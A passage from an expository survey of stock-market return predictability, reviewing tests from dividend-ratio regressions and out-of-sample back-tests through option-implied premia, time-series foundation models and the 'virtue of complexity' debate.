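| Book value / market value | Significant at short horizons, weaker at long ones |
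| Treasury bill rate | Significant at one month only |
| Long-term minus short-term interest rate | Significant at all four horizons |
| Yield gap between riskier and safer company bonds | Not significant |

With annual instead of monthly data, none of the six was significant at the 5% level. Kostakis and colleagues conclude that the dividend ratio's well-known success at horizons of three to five years seems to be an artefact of unreliable tests.

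Their simulations also show why a long-horizon result that is not significant is weak evidence against predictability. As the horizon grew, a correct test became less likely to detect predictability that existed. Hjalmarsson's simulations generally showed the same loss of power. In these simulations, the most powerful test of a monthly relation used monthly returns, although earlier researchers had often assumed that long returns were less noisy and so made tests more powerful.

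### The evidence from dividend growth

Cochrane (2008), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, defended predictability with a different kind of evidence. His argument starts from an approximation that Campbell and Shiller derived. If z is the log of the dividend-price ratio, the log return over the next year is

return ≈ constant + z(t) − 0.936 z(t+1) + dividend growth

The 0.936 reflects the average level of the ratio in their data. The equation is close to an accounting identity, because a return consists only of dividends and changes in price. If the dividend ratio is high today, either returns will be high, dividends will grow slowly, or the ratio will stay high.

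Regressing each term on z(t) gives a relation between the coefficients:

b(return) = 1 − 0.936 φ + b(dividend growth)

With φ = 0.953, the return coefficient must exceed the dividend-growth coefficient by about 0.11. If returns are unpredictable, a dividend-price ratio 10% above normal must forecast dividend growth about 1.1 percentage points lower next year. The ratio varies a lot, so if it does not forecast dividend growth, it must forecast returns.

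In Cochrane's US data, high dividend ratios did not precede slower dividend growth. He simulated data in which returns were unpredictable and dividend growth was predictable enough to satisfy the identity. The return coefficient was as large as the actual one in about a fifth of the simulations, so the return regression alone was weak evidence of predictability. But the dividend-growth coefficient was as high as the actual one in only about 2% of simulations. Adding up the effects over an unlimited horizon gave similarly strong evidence that returns were predictable.

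This is a better argument than a rising R² because it also uses data on dividend growth, which the return regressions ignore. Kostakis and colleagues tested only returns, so their results do not answer it. But it depends on how companies set dividends, and that has changed. Fama and French estimated that companies closed about 49% of the gap between actual and target dividends each year from 1927 to 1956, but only 11% from 1957 to 1986. If managers spread the effect of bad news over many years of dividends, a low share price may correctly forecast poor dividends that come too late for a one-year regression to detect. The result is also sensitive to the data. In one set of estimates that includes the 1990s, a 1% higher dividend yield predicts dividend growth 0.13% lower the next year, slightly more than the identity requires if returns are unpredictable.

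### Predictability at particular time scales

The objections so far depend on the assumption that one monthly or yearly relation generates returns at every horizon. Bandi, Perron and colleagues (2015) reject that assumption in *The scale of predictability*. They treat returns as a sum of components, some lasting a year or two and others a decade or more, each with its own shocks. Technological change or an ageing population might drive a slow component without showing up in monthly data.

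Bandi and colleagues used filters to extract components at different time scales and tested whether the variance of the stock market predicted returns at each scale. Investors should want higher returns when risk is higher, but this relation is hard to find in ordinary data. They found it in the components with cycles of 8 to 16 years, where past variance explained about 56% of the variation in returns. They found a similar result using the variance of household consumption.

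They confirmed this without filters by regressing the return over the next several years on average variance over the same number of past years. In the standard model, the slope should shrink towards zero as both periods lengthen, because the predictor's influence fades. In the data, the slope rose strongly up to about ten years. They also argue that the usual statistical objections to long-horizon tests do not affect regressions on the separate components.

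But a century contains only about six to twelve cycles of this length. Two slow-moving series can easily rise and fall together by chance over so few cycles, so the 56% is weaker evidence than it would be with hundreds of independent observations. If the finding is right, it favours direct forecasts over recursive ones at long horizons, because a one-month model would miss the slow component.

### A recent predictor at one to twelve months

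Newer predictors often change faster than valuation ratios, which avoids some of these problems. In *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns*, Babiak, Baruník and Kurka (2026) measured how strongly each of 6,770 US stocks' price moves within a day were skewed towards large gains or large losses. Their predictor is the spread of this measure across stocks in the last week of each month. From December 2000 to December 2022, a wide spread preceded low S&P 500 returns relative to the safe rate.

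| Horizon | R², overlapping returns | R², separate periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| 3 months | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 6 months | 11.2% | 12.7% |
| 12 months | 9.5% | 13.2% |

These figures are for the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but wider gaps gave similar results. The relation was significant at the 1% level at all four horizons in the test of Kostakis and colleagues, so overlap does not explain it. Extreme persistence does not explain it either, because the predictor's autocorrelation is modest. Babiak and colleagues also report that the predictor forecast better than the historical average out of sample.

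The one-month R² is surprisingly high. Campbell and Thompson's rule compares R² with the squared monthly Sharpe ratio, which is about 1.2%. By that rule, an investor using the forecasts could more than quadruple the average return above the safe rate, before trading costs and partly by taking more risk. The sample is short, with only 22 separate years, and the twelve-month R² falls to 6.6% when recessions are excluded. The predictive power appeared only in months with Federal Reserve policy announcements.

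None of the corrected tests accounts for choosing the best of many variables. A useless predictor would produce a one-month test statistic this strong about 0.09% of the time. The chance that at least one predictor would do so is about 4.5% among fifty useless, unrelated predictors and about 37% among five hundred. Researchers have tried an unknown number of variables on the same US returns, including many they never published, so there is no reliable way to adjust the in-sample probability. A significant result can provide strong evidence against chance if the variable was chosen before anyone looked at the data, but for a variable chosen afterwards, performance on returns not used to choose it is more convincing.

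## Back-tests that use only the data available at the time

In a back-test, the researcher goes through past dates in order, refitting the equation at each date to the data known by then and forecasting the next month or year. In the in-sample regressions, by contrast, returns from the 1980s helped set the coefficients that "predicted" returns in the 1930s.

Using later data can make a back-test look much better. One well-known predictor compares household consumption with wealth and income, using estimated weights. Welch and Goyal tested it on annual US returns with data from 1945 to 2005. The out-of-sample R² was 16.8% when they estimated the weights from the whole period, but −4.3% when they re-estimated them each year from the data available by then.

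### Standard predictors against the historical average

Welch and Goyal applied the same test to the predictors that economists had proposed by 2006. The table gives some of their annual results for forecasts that start 20 years after each variable's data begin. The R² values include a small adjustment for the number of coefficients.

| Predictor | In sample, all years | Out of sample, all years | Out of sample, 1976–2005 |
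|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends / price | 0.5% | −2.1% | −15.1% |
| Earnings / price | 1.1% | −1.8% | −6.0% |
| Book value / market value | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Companies' investment / capital | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Shares as a proportion of new financing | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |

Only the financing variable beat the historical average by a statistically significant margin, and it did so because of the oil shock of 1973–75. Among the regressions that an investor could have run, the one that used all the standard variables together had the highest in-sample R², 13.8%, but its out-of-sample R² was −139%. In a 2004 draft, Welch and Goyal reported that 46 of 51 annual regressions had larger errors than the historical average.

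The results depend on the dates chosen. For the earnings ratio, starting the data in 1927 and the forecasts in 1947 raises the out-of-sample R² from −1.8% to 3.4%, although the R² for the last thirty years is still negative.

A regression can also lose to the average when its predictor works. Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, derive a rule of thumb for a regression with one predictor:

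expected out-of-sample R² ≈ true R² − 1/t

where t is the number of past observations. If σ² is the variance of returns and V that of the predictor, the estimated slope has an error variance of about σ²/(tV). Multiplying the slope by the predictor turns this into a forecast error with variance σ²/t, which is 1/t of the variance of returns. With 240 months of data, a predictor needs a true monthly R² above 0.42% just to tie with the historical average.

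For annual forecasts that start after 20 years and continue for more than a century, 1/t averages about 1.7%. The dividend and earnings ratios therefore did about as well as useless predictors would have. But with so few years, their scores are also compatible with a true R² of 1 or 2%. Campbell and Thompson (2005) showed in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* that even a genuine predictor with a stable coefficient is quite likely to do badly in such tests for a long time.

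Welch and Goyal replied that estimation error should do the most harm early, when the data are short, but their predictors forecast fairly well until the mid-1970s and badly afterwards. The dividend ratio had more than a century of data by 1976, so under the rule the loss from estimation error is below 1%, far too little to explain −15.1%. Even with coefficients fitted to the whole sample in hindsight, the dividend ratio did worse than the average over those thirty years. Either the relation had changed or the period was unlucky. The long bull market of the 1990s, when high returns followed low dividend yields, contributed heavily to the poor result.

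### Restrictions from theory

Campbell and Thompson argued in 2008 that no sensible investor would have used some of these forecasts. In the early 1930s, share prices were very low relative to earnings, which should point to high future returns. But the regression had a negative slope at the time, so it predicted that stocks would do worse than safe debt.

They therefore set to zero any slope with the wrong sign and any negative forecast of the equity premium. These restrictions almost always improved the monthly forecasts and never made them worse. With the restrictions applied, all four valuation ratios and three interest-rate variables had an out-of-sample R² of at least 2% in annual tests.

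Campbell and Thompson also tried forecasts with no estimated slope at all. In a company that grows steadily, shareholders receive the dividend yield plus growth, and growth comes from the profits that the company keeps:

expected return = D/P + (1 − D/E) × ROE

where D/P is the dividend yield, D/E the share of earnings paid out as dividends, and ROE the return on the company's equity after inflation. With a dividend yield of 2%, a payout of 40% and a return on equity of 10%, the forecast is 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 8% a year after inflation. Subtracting the average real interest rate gives a forecast of the equity premium. The table shows the monthly out-of-sample R² for several valuation ratios, with and without such adjustments for growth.

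| How the forecaster sets the coefficients | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | −0.66% | 0.32% |
| Regression with restricted signs | −0.45% | 0.43% |
| Fixed by theory | 0.24% | 0.97% |

The annual R² ranged from 1.85% to 7.99% when the coefficients were fixed by theory. The valuation ratios forecast best from 1927 to 1956 and worst from 1980 to 2005, when companies increasingly bought back shares instead of paying dividends. Even then, the earnings-based ratios beat the historical average in monthly forecasts.

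The restrictions may help mainly by making the forecasts less extreme. Guo and Wachter tested this on 46 predictors, whose median monthly out-of-sample R² was −0.25%. Ruling out negative forecasts raised the median to −0.06%. Capping forecasts at twice the historical average has no such basis in theory, but it raised the median almost as much, to −0.09%. Using both limits raised it to −0.01%. Campbell and Thompson accept that a false restriction can improve forecasts if it removes more noise than it adds bias. Their sign restriction may also rely on some hindsight, because they took the expected sign of each slope from the full sample.

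### Averaging many forecasts

Another way to reduce noise is to average forecasts from different predictors. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou did this in 2010 with 15 of the variables that Welch and Goyal had tested. They regressed quarterly S&P 500 returns from 1947 on each variable separately and made forecasts from 1965 to 2005. The individual regressions did not improve on the historical average, but the simple mean of their 15 forecasts did. Löffler (2021) describes and repeats the test in *Equity Premium Forecasts Tend to Perform Worse Against a Buy-and-Hold Benchmark*.

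The rule of thumb helps to explain how this can happen. Suppose 15 unrelated predictors each have a true monthly R² of 0.05%, and the forecaster has 240 months of data. Each regression alone has an expected out-of-sample R² of 0.05% − 0.42% = −0.37%, where 0.42% is the loss from estimation error. Averaging the 15 forecasts partly cancels the estimation errors and reduces this loss to 0.42%/15 = 0.03%.

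Averaging also shrinks each predictor's signal to a fifteenth of its size, but the forecast now contains 15 signals. If R² is the true figure for one predictor and K the number of predictors, the expected out-of-sample R² of the average is

2R² − R²/K − 1/(Kt)

which is 0.10% − 0.003% − 0.03%, or about 0.07%. Real predictors overlap a good deal, since several of them have the share price in the denominator, so their errors cancel less completely.

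### The retest of 46 variables

Goyal and colleagues tested 29 newer predictors and the 17 older ones with data to the end of 2021. At most nine or ten of the newer ones passed both in sample and out of sample.

An earlier draft of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, lists results for each of 46 variables with data to 2020. Only five were significant at the 10% level or better both in sample and out of sample. The newer ones are accruals (the part of companies' reported profits that they have not received in cash), companies' cash flow, and the growth of household spending late in the year. The older ones are the Treasury bill rate and the ratio of companies' investment to their capital.

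The next table compares the results of Welch and colleagues with the monthly tests of Guo and Wachter, whose data for these variables run to November 2024. Welch and colleagues tested two versions of the annual forecasts, so the annual rows have two figures.

| Predictor | Forecast period | Out-of-sample R², data to 2020 | Monthly out-of-sample R², data to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | Month | 0.1% | 0.45% |
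| Investment / capital | Quarter | 2.3% | 0.77% |
| Growth of household spending | Year | 6.9%, 4.9% | 0.16% |
| Accruals | Year | 16.7%, 12.5% | −0.81% |
| Cash flow | Year | −7.3%, 5.2% | −0.70% |

The investment ratio has the most consistent record. Companies tend to invest heavily when investors accept low returns, so a high ratio precedes low returns. The ratio was significant at the 1% level in sample and out of sample, and it also did well in the later monthly test. But it had failed in Welch and Goyal's annual test with data to 2005, and its slope in the second half of the newer sample was less than half its slope in the first.

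Accruals had by far the highest annual R², but the data start only in 1965, which leaves about 35 annual forecasts if they begin 20 years later. In the monthly test, accruals had no relation with returns even in sample. An annual accounting figure may be badly timed for monthly forecasts, which could explain part of the difference.

If 46 variables were all useless, four or five would still pass an in-sample test at the 10% level by luck, although fewer would also pass out of sample. The survivors are therefore too few to show by themselves that annual returns are predictable. None of them is a valuation ratio.

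### What a small R² is worth

The monthly R² values that survive are mostly below 1%. Campbell and Thompson's rule of dividing R² by the squared Sharpe ratio explains why that can still matter. To derive it, let γ be the investor's risk aversion, which measures the dislike of variance. If μ is the average return above the safe rate and σ² its variance, the investor does best by putting the following share of wealth in stocks:

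share in stocks = μ / (γσ²)

The average gain above the safe rate is this share times μ, which is S²/γ, where S = μ/σ is the Sharpe ratio. Now suppose a forecast explains a fraction R² of the variance of returns. The investor holds more stocks when the forecast is high and fewer when it is low, and the remaining variance is σ²(1 − R²). The average gain becomes

(S² + R²) / (γ(1 − R²))

Dividing the increase by the original S²/γ gives

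proportional increase = [R² / (1 − R²)] × [(1 + S²) / S²]

An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.4 corresponds to a monthly one of 0.4/√12 = 0.115, whose square is 1.33%. A forecast with a monthly R² of 0.5% then raises the average return above the safe rate by 0.005025 × 76 = 38%. For an investor with a risk aversion of 3, that return rises from 5.3% a year to 7.4%.

About half of this compensates the investor for taking more risk. The investor's Sharpe ratio rises by about 17%, from 0.40 to 0.47, and the portfolio's volatility also rises by about 17%. After subtracting the investor's penalty for risk, the forecast is worth about 1% a year. The investor has to trade a lot to earn it. If monthly stock returns have a standard deviation of 4.33%, the investor holds an average of about 89% of wealth in stocks, and this share is below 35% or above 143% in about a third of months.

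The formula also assumes that the investor knows the true relation. Campbell and Thompson repeated the calculation with forecasts an investor could have made at the time, and limited the share in stocks to between 0% and 150%. The gains varied across predictors and periods but were commonly about 0.5% a year before trading costs.

### Buy-and-hold as a benchmark

The baseline for these gains is an investor who uses the same formula with the historical average as the forecast. That investor also trades, because the average and the estimated variance keep changing. Löffler compared this investor's strategy with holding stocks all the time, using every 50-year sample of S&P 500 data between 1926 and 2020. The first 20 years of each sample provided the initial average, and the other 30 were used for the test.

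Buy-and-hold had a higher Sharpe ratio in 92% of the samples and a higher return after the penalty for risk in 84%. The samples overlap heavily because the test years, 1946 to 2020, contain only two and a half separate 30-year periods. US stocks also did unusually well in those years. But buy-and-hold's advantage was already visible when the research that followed Welch and Goyal began.

A weak benchmark can make an uninformative forecast look valuable. Löffler added at least 0.81 percentage points a month to the historical average and used the result as a forecast from 1990 to 2014. This forecast contains no information about which months will be good, but it beat the usual benchmark by 1.39% a year after the penalty for risk, because its optimism kept the investor's share in stocks at or near the upper limit.

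He then repeated two much-cited studies with both benchmarks. The first was the averaging study of Rapach, Strauss and Zhou. The second, by Rapach, Ringgenberg and Zhou (2016), used short interest to forecast returns. Short interest is the amount of stock that investors have borrowed and sold, hoping that prices will fall. The table gives the yearly gain after the penalty for risk.

| Forecast | Gain over the historical-average strategy | Gain over buy-and-hold |
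|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 regressions, 1965–2005 | 2.39% | −0.14% |
| Short interest, one month ahead, 1990–2014 | 4.17% | 2.46% |
| Short interest, twelve months ahead, 1990–2014 | 3.43% | 1.39% |

None of the gains over buy-and-hold is statistically significant. The mean of 15 regressions had no gain at all, even though its forecasts were more accurate than the historical average. The short-interest gain of 2.46% a year would be valuable if it were real, but 25 years of data are too few to tell it from luck.

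### Timing the market without forecasting its return

Guo and Wachter reach a more favourable verdict on the same 46 variables that Goyal and colleagues tested. They built a portfolio for each variable that bets on or against the stock market without predicting how large the return will be. Each month, the portfolio's position in stocks is

position = ± (x − average of past x) × 5% / s

where x is the predictor and s is the volatility that such bets have had so far. The sign is plus if betting on high values of x has made money up to that date, and minus if it has lost money. The 5% is a target for monthly volatility, and the position cannot exceed three times the investor's capital in either direction.

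From 1926 to 2024, these portfolios earned an average alpha (return beyond what their exposure to the stock market explains) of 0.16% a month, with a t-statistic of 4.57. Yet the same predictors had an average out-of-sample R² of −0.62%, and the R² was negative for more than half of them.

Both results can be true because R² penalises a forecast for getting the size wrong. Suppose a model predicts a return 3 points above average and the actual return is 1 point above. The model misses by 2 points and the historical average by 1, so their squared errors are 4 and 1, and the model does worse on R². An investor who bought stocks on the forecast would still have made money.

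The rule of thumb leads to the same conclusion. Guo and Wachter estimate that the 46 predictors had an average true monthly R² of 0.14%. With 500 months of data, estimation error lowers the expected out-of-sample R² by 0.20 percentage points, to −0.06%. In simulations with genuine predictors of about this strength, the average out-of-sample R² was typically −0.22%, but the portfolios typically had an alpha of 0.11% a month. When the simulated predictors were useless, the average alpha was close to zero.

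A forecaster can still use such weak information by shrinking the forecast towards the historical average. With a true R² of 0.14% and 500 months of data, keeping about 41% of the predicted deviation from the average works best. This raises the expected out-of-sample R² from −0.06% to +0.06%, which is better than forecasting the historical average, but by far too little to notice in a chart of the index.

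The alpha from a single predictor is also modest. At the target volatility, 0.16% a month gives a yearly return-to-risk ratio of about 0.11, compared with roughly 0.4 for the stock market. Combining the portfolios works better because their risks partly cancel. For an investor with a risk aversion of 3, adding the combined portfolio was worth about 1.5% a year after the penalty for risk. These returns are before trading costs.

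Goyal and colleagues had also examined timing portfolios and thought the results weakened the case for the predictors. They compared the portfolios' average returns with those from holding stocks, whereas Guo and Wachter adjust for the portfolios' lower exposure to the market. The adjustment is reasonable for an investor who can add these portfolios to an existing holding of stocks.

The gains disappear in the years after each original study's data end.

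| Period | Average alpha per month | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the original study's data | 0.32% | 2.97 |
| During the original study's data | 0.20% | 4.86 |
| After the original study's data | 0.01% | 0.16 |

The gains in the earliest period are evidence against pure luck, because the original researchers had not used those years to choose their variables. Guo and Wachter think that investors read the studies and traded on them until the gains disappeared. A change in the economy could also have ended the gains. The estimate for the latest period is precise enough to make a continuing alpha of 0.20% unlikely, so the historical success of these predictors gives little reason to use them now.

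### Expected returns from option prices

Martin (2017) proposed a forecast that needs no regression on past returns. He inferred the expected return over the next one to twelve months from the prices of options, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a fixed price. Options cost more when investors expect larger moves, so the prices of many options together imply a variance for the index over the period until the options expire. Twelve-month options give a twelve-month forecast directly, with no need to run a one-month model repeatedly.

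The formula for the share in stocks implies that an investor with a risk aversion of 1 who chooses to hold exactly 100% in stocks must expect a return above the safe rate equal to the variance. A more cautious investor would require a higher return. The variance implied by option prices is therefore a plausible lower limit for the equity premium, and Martin argued that it is close enough to the premium to serve as the forecast. If options imply a volatility of 20% a year, the forecast premium is 0.20² = 4%. If they imply 40%, as in a crisis, it is 16%.

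Later tests have been mixed. With data to 2020, Welch and colleagues found an in-sample R² of 5.7%, significant only at the 10% level, and an out-of-sample R² of −2.9%. In Guo and Wachter's monthly data from 1996 to August 2023, the relation with returns was not significant. The out-of-sample R² was −0.02% when forecasts started after 20 years of data and −3.17% when they started after ten. The timing portfolio lost money, but the loss was not statistically significant.

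These tests used an estimated coefficient for Martin's measure, although his theory gives its value. They therefore show mainly that a forecaster should not re-estimate the coefficient from a short history. Guo and Wachter also fixed the coefficients of eight predictors, including Martin's, at their theoretical values, and forecasts improved overall. However, the option data cover fewer than 28 years and include only a few crises in which the forecast differed greatly from the historical average.

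### Ten and twenty years ahead

At much longer horizons, valuation seems to matter more. Ma, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Long-Term Expected Returns*, compared 15 methods of forecasting S&P 500 returns, dividends included, over ten and twenty years. Their preferred method adds three parts:

expected return = dividend yield + past dividend growth + predicted change in valuation

A regression predicts the last part from a price-earnings ratio that uses earnings averaged over ten years and assumes that investors reinvest their dividends. When this ratio is high, the model usually predicts that it will fall and reduce returns. The table gives out-of-sample R² values relative to the historical average.

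| Method | 10 years, 1891–2020 | 10 years, 1988–2020 | 20 years, 1891–2020 | 20 years, 1988–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield alone | −11.5% | −4.2% | 12.0% | 57.0% |
| Dividend yield and growth | 2.6% | −5.0% | −14.9% | −26.1% |
| Price-earnings ratio alone | 20.4% | −9.7% | 31.6% | −76.7% |
| All three parts | 30.5% | 24.2% | 37.2% | 57.1% |

A 30.5% cut in mean squared error makes the typical error about 17% smaller, but the errors remain large. Over ten years, the three-part forecast missed the average yearly return by 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for the historical average. A miss of that size every year leaves the investor's wealth at the end of the decade 42% above or 30% below the forecast.

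The period from 1891 to 2020 contains at most 13 separate decades and six separate 20-year periods. The period from 1988 to 2020 contains three separate decades and only one 20-year period. The 57.1% in the last column is therefore based on little more than a single outcome, which helps explain why the figures in that column vary so widely.

If a useless forecast had an even chance of beating the historical average in each decade, it would have to do so in at least ten of 13 decades for the result to have a probability below 5%. With three decades, even a perfect record would have a probability of 12.5%. The preferred model also began to add value only around 1940, and its earliest forecasts were based on only about two separate decades of returns.

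Ma and colleagues checked their results against simulations in which returns were unpredictable. For 20-year forecasts, the upper end of the simulated 95% range for the out-of-sample R² was 2.7%, far below the actual 37.2%. They say they matched the predictors' averages, spreads and correlations with each other, but they don't mention how slowly valuation ratios change. Slow-moving predictors produce more chance patterns in overlapping returns, so the simulated range may be too narrow. The preferred model was also the best of 15. Its average absolute error was not significantly smaller than that of a simpler model based on companies' net payments to shareholders.

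Failures at these horizons are equally hard to interpret. Ma and colleagues also ran simulations in which the dividend yield does predict ten-year returns, with a strength estimated from the data. The dividend yield's actual out-of-sample R² of −11.5% was within the range these simulations produced.

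## Machine-learning forecasts, and scores that overstate their skill

Most of the back-tests described so far used regressions with a few coefficients. Machine-learning models can also fit curves, thresholds and combinations of predictors, and some are trained on huge numbers of other series before being applied to a stock index. This flexibility helps only if returns contain a pattern, and it makes a model more likely to fit noise. This overfitting is easy to miss because several common scores are high even for forecasts that contain no information.

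### Foundation models on index futures

A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained on many series that can forecast a new one without retraining. In November 2026, Upadhyay tested six families of these models on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. Upadhyay wrote the analysis plan before scoring the test data, which ran from January 2025 to spring 2026, to guard against picking a favourable model, horizon or measure afterwards. The plan was a time-stamped local file, which gives weaker protection than an entry in a public registry.

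Five of the models forecast 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes ahead, using each of four versions of the data: prices, returns, returns scaled by recent volatility, and prices sampled by trading volume instead of by the clock. Across two markets, there were 160 combinations, and even the best had a mean absolute error 0.7% larger than the no-change forecast's. The sixth model, Kronos, was trained on more than 12 billion records of market prices. In a separate test on earlier Nasdaq data, its error was 72% larger than the no-change forecast's.

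The models mostly failed by predicting moves that were too large. When Upadhyay gave each past one-minute return a random sign, which leaves no direction to predict, the models predicted moves about as large as on real data. The worst errors came from the volume-sampled data, where the models had to run for 200 to 1,100 steps, and one combination had an error 139 times that of a no-change forecast. Removing the drift from these forecasts reduced the ratios to between 1.06 and 1.6, so accumulated bias caused most of the excess error, as in Yang's 336-step experiment.

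These results do not show whether such models can forecast an index months ahead. Each model received only the last 400 minutes of data, which contain almost no information about slow-moving predictors such as the dividend yield. The no-change benchmark is also much harder to beat at such short horizons. Adding the drift would cut its mean squared error by only 0.02% over two trading hours, compared with 13.8% over a year in the earlier example. A model that simply continued the trend could therefore do worse than the no-change forecast at two hours and beat it easily at twelve months, with no additional information.

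One of Upadhyay's simulations, which is more relevant to long horizons, used artificial returns whose direction repeated from one minute to the next 80% of the time. Two of the models, Chronos-2 and TiRex, had errors 2 to 3% below those of a no-change forecast at five minutes but 7 to 12% above them at thirty. Even a forecaster who knew the rule could cut the error by only about 1% at thirty minutes. The expected direction k minutes ahead is 0.6^k times the latest one, so the predictable part of the total move never exceeds 1.5 minutes' worth of movement, while the noise grows with the square root of the horizon. A monthly model with information about only the next month or two has the same problem when forecasting a year ahead.

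In the simulations, even the forecaster who knew the rule rarely passed the test when the direction repeated 60% of the time or less. The test could therefore have missed a small advantage, and the results are better evidence against large advantages than against small ones.

Upadhyay also tested Kronos on the next day's return. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.116 with Nasdaq returns over 349 trading days, and a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. Trading one small contract in the forecast direction earned $4,682, but holding the contract earned $13,587. In the next sample of 119 days, the correlation was −0.008.

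### Foundation models on daily stock returns

Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025), in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, ran a much larger test on the daily returns of individual stocks, with 34 years of data from 94 countries and regions. They tested three versions of foundation models: as published, further trained on financial data (fine-tuned), and trained from scratch on financial data alone. The table gives some of their US results for Chronos, a foundation model, and CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. The Sharpe ratios, calculated before trading costs, are for portfolios that buy the stocks with the highest forecast returns and bet against those with the lowest.

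| Model | R², 5 days of past returns | R², 512 days of past returns | Sharpe ratio, 512 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% | 6.39 |
| Chronos as published | −46.86% | −1.37% | 2.92 |
| Chronos after fine-tuning | −17.02% | −1.89% | 0.07 at most |

Training Chronos from scratch on financial data raised its Sharpe ratio to 5.42. Another model, TimesFM, reached 7.62 when trained on global returns and company characteristics, so the designs can work on returns. The published versions' training on other kinds of series transferred poorly.

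The high Sharpe ratios cannot carry over to an index forecast. A portfolio that bets on some stocks and against others cancels most of their shared movement, which is what an index forecaster has to predict. The portfolios also trade every day, and with costs of 0.4% of the amount traded, every model in the cost comparison lost money. CatBoost's directional accuracy was only about 51%, which is valuable across thousands of stocks but almost useless for a single series observed twelve times a year.

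### A monthly model with 12,000 coefficients

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) argue that simple models severely understate how predictable the market is, and that models with more coefficients than observations do better. The main dispute about forecasts at a one-month horizon is over this claim.

Their largest model starts from 15 variables, mostly ones Welch and Goyal had tested. It turns them into 12,000 predictors by taking sines and cosines of randomly weighted sums, then regresses monthly market returns on all of them. The regression can use as little as twelve months of data, which means a thousand coefficients per observation.

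With so many coefficients, infinitely many solutions fit the twelve returns exactly. Ridge regression chooses among them by minimising

average squared error + z × Σ β²

where the β are the coefficients and z is a penalty on large ones. As z approaches zero, the method picks the smallest coefficients that still fit the data exactly. Kelly (2025), in *The Virtue of Complexity*, explains why more predictors might help. Nobody knows the true relation between the variables and returns, and a larger model can approximate it better. A larger model also has more exact solutions to choose from, so it can find one with smaller coefficients, which makes the forecasts less erratic.

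The investor in the test holds stocks in proportion to the forecast. On US data from 1926 to 2020, the strategy's return and Sharpe ratio rose with the number of predictors. With the largest models, the strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, and its alpha relative to holding the market had a t-statistic of 2.9.

### Error that falls without any learning

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, show that the errors of such models can fall as they grow even when there is nothing to learn. Let γ be the number of coefficients per observation and σ² the variance of returns. If all true coefficients are zero, γ is above 1 and the penalty is close to zero, the model's extra mean squared error is

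σ² / (γ − 1)

With uncorrelated predictors of equal variance, the extra error is 10σ² with 1.1 coefficients per observation, σ² with two, and 0.001σ² with 1,001. The error falls only because the predicted deviations from the average return in the training data shrink towards zero, so the forecast approaches that average.

Under the same assumptions, the best penalty is

z* = γσ² / r²

where r² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. As r² approaches zero, the best penalty becomes infinite, and the 12,000 predictors drop out of the forecast. In the US data, a procedure that chose the penalty from past returns alone picked the largest available value in 48% of months.

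The next table compares the resulting strategies. All use the latest twelve months of data. The regressions include an intercept, so they can predict the average return without using the other predictors.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 1931–1974 | Sharpe ratio, 1975–2020 | t-statistic of alpha, 1931–2020 | The same, after also adjusting for the 12-month average strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 | – | – |
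| Average of the last 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 | 2.70 | – |
| 12,000 predictors, almost no penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 | 3.18 | 1.46 |
| 12,000 predictors, penalty chosen from past data | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2.82 | 0.69 |

The large model did about as well as the average of the last twelve monthly returns, and neither had a significant alpha after 1975. Guo and colleagues also replaced the predictors with blocks of them from other, randomly chosen dates. The model with the real predictors had a lower Sharpe ratio than two thirds of these scrambled versions.

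The 12-month average, which the paper calls a historical average, is a far noisier forecast than an average over many decades. If monthly returns are independent with variance σ², the error in a 12-month average adds σ²/12, or 8%, to the mean squared error of a one-month forecast. The large model had an R² of about −1% relative to this average, so it would probably have been much less accurate than a long-run average. The model's timing profits before 1975 came from good years tending to continue, which a forecaster could exploit without the 12,000 predictors.

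### Nagel's explanation and the authors' replies

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains how the model ends up following recent returns. When a regression has more coefficients than observations and almost no penalty, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training data. Returns get more weight if the predictors just before them resembled today's predictors. With thousands of random sines and cosines, the similarity between two dates approaches

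exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the original 15 variables on the two dates. A distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.61, and a distance of 1 gives 0.14.

Most of these variables change slowly, so the most similar month in a twelve-month window is usually the latest one. The forecast therefore puts most weight on recent returns, which makes it a momentum strategy, a bet that recent gains or losses will continue. When the variables are volatile, all past months look less similar and all the weights shrink, so the strategy takes smaller positions. Twelve months of data are too few for the method to find similar conditions in the distant past and learn what followed them, as it could with decades of data.

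Nagel then built a simple imitation of the large model's strategy. It weights the past 12 monthly returns, from 12/78 for the latest down to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides their weighted sum by the average variance of the 15 variables. Adjusting for this strategy cut the large model's alpha by about two thirds and its t-statistic from 2.4 to 0.9. Nagel also altered the returns so that losses tended to follow gains. The large model's positions still followed momentum and lost money, which is hard to explain if it had learned from the data that momentum was profitable.

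Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that these challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. According to the summary in 양 (2025), *Virtue of Complexity*, they object that Nagel changed only the returns, so there was no reason to expect the model to find a link between the old predictors and the new returns. That would explain why the model failed to make money, but not why it consistently bet in the losing direction.

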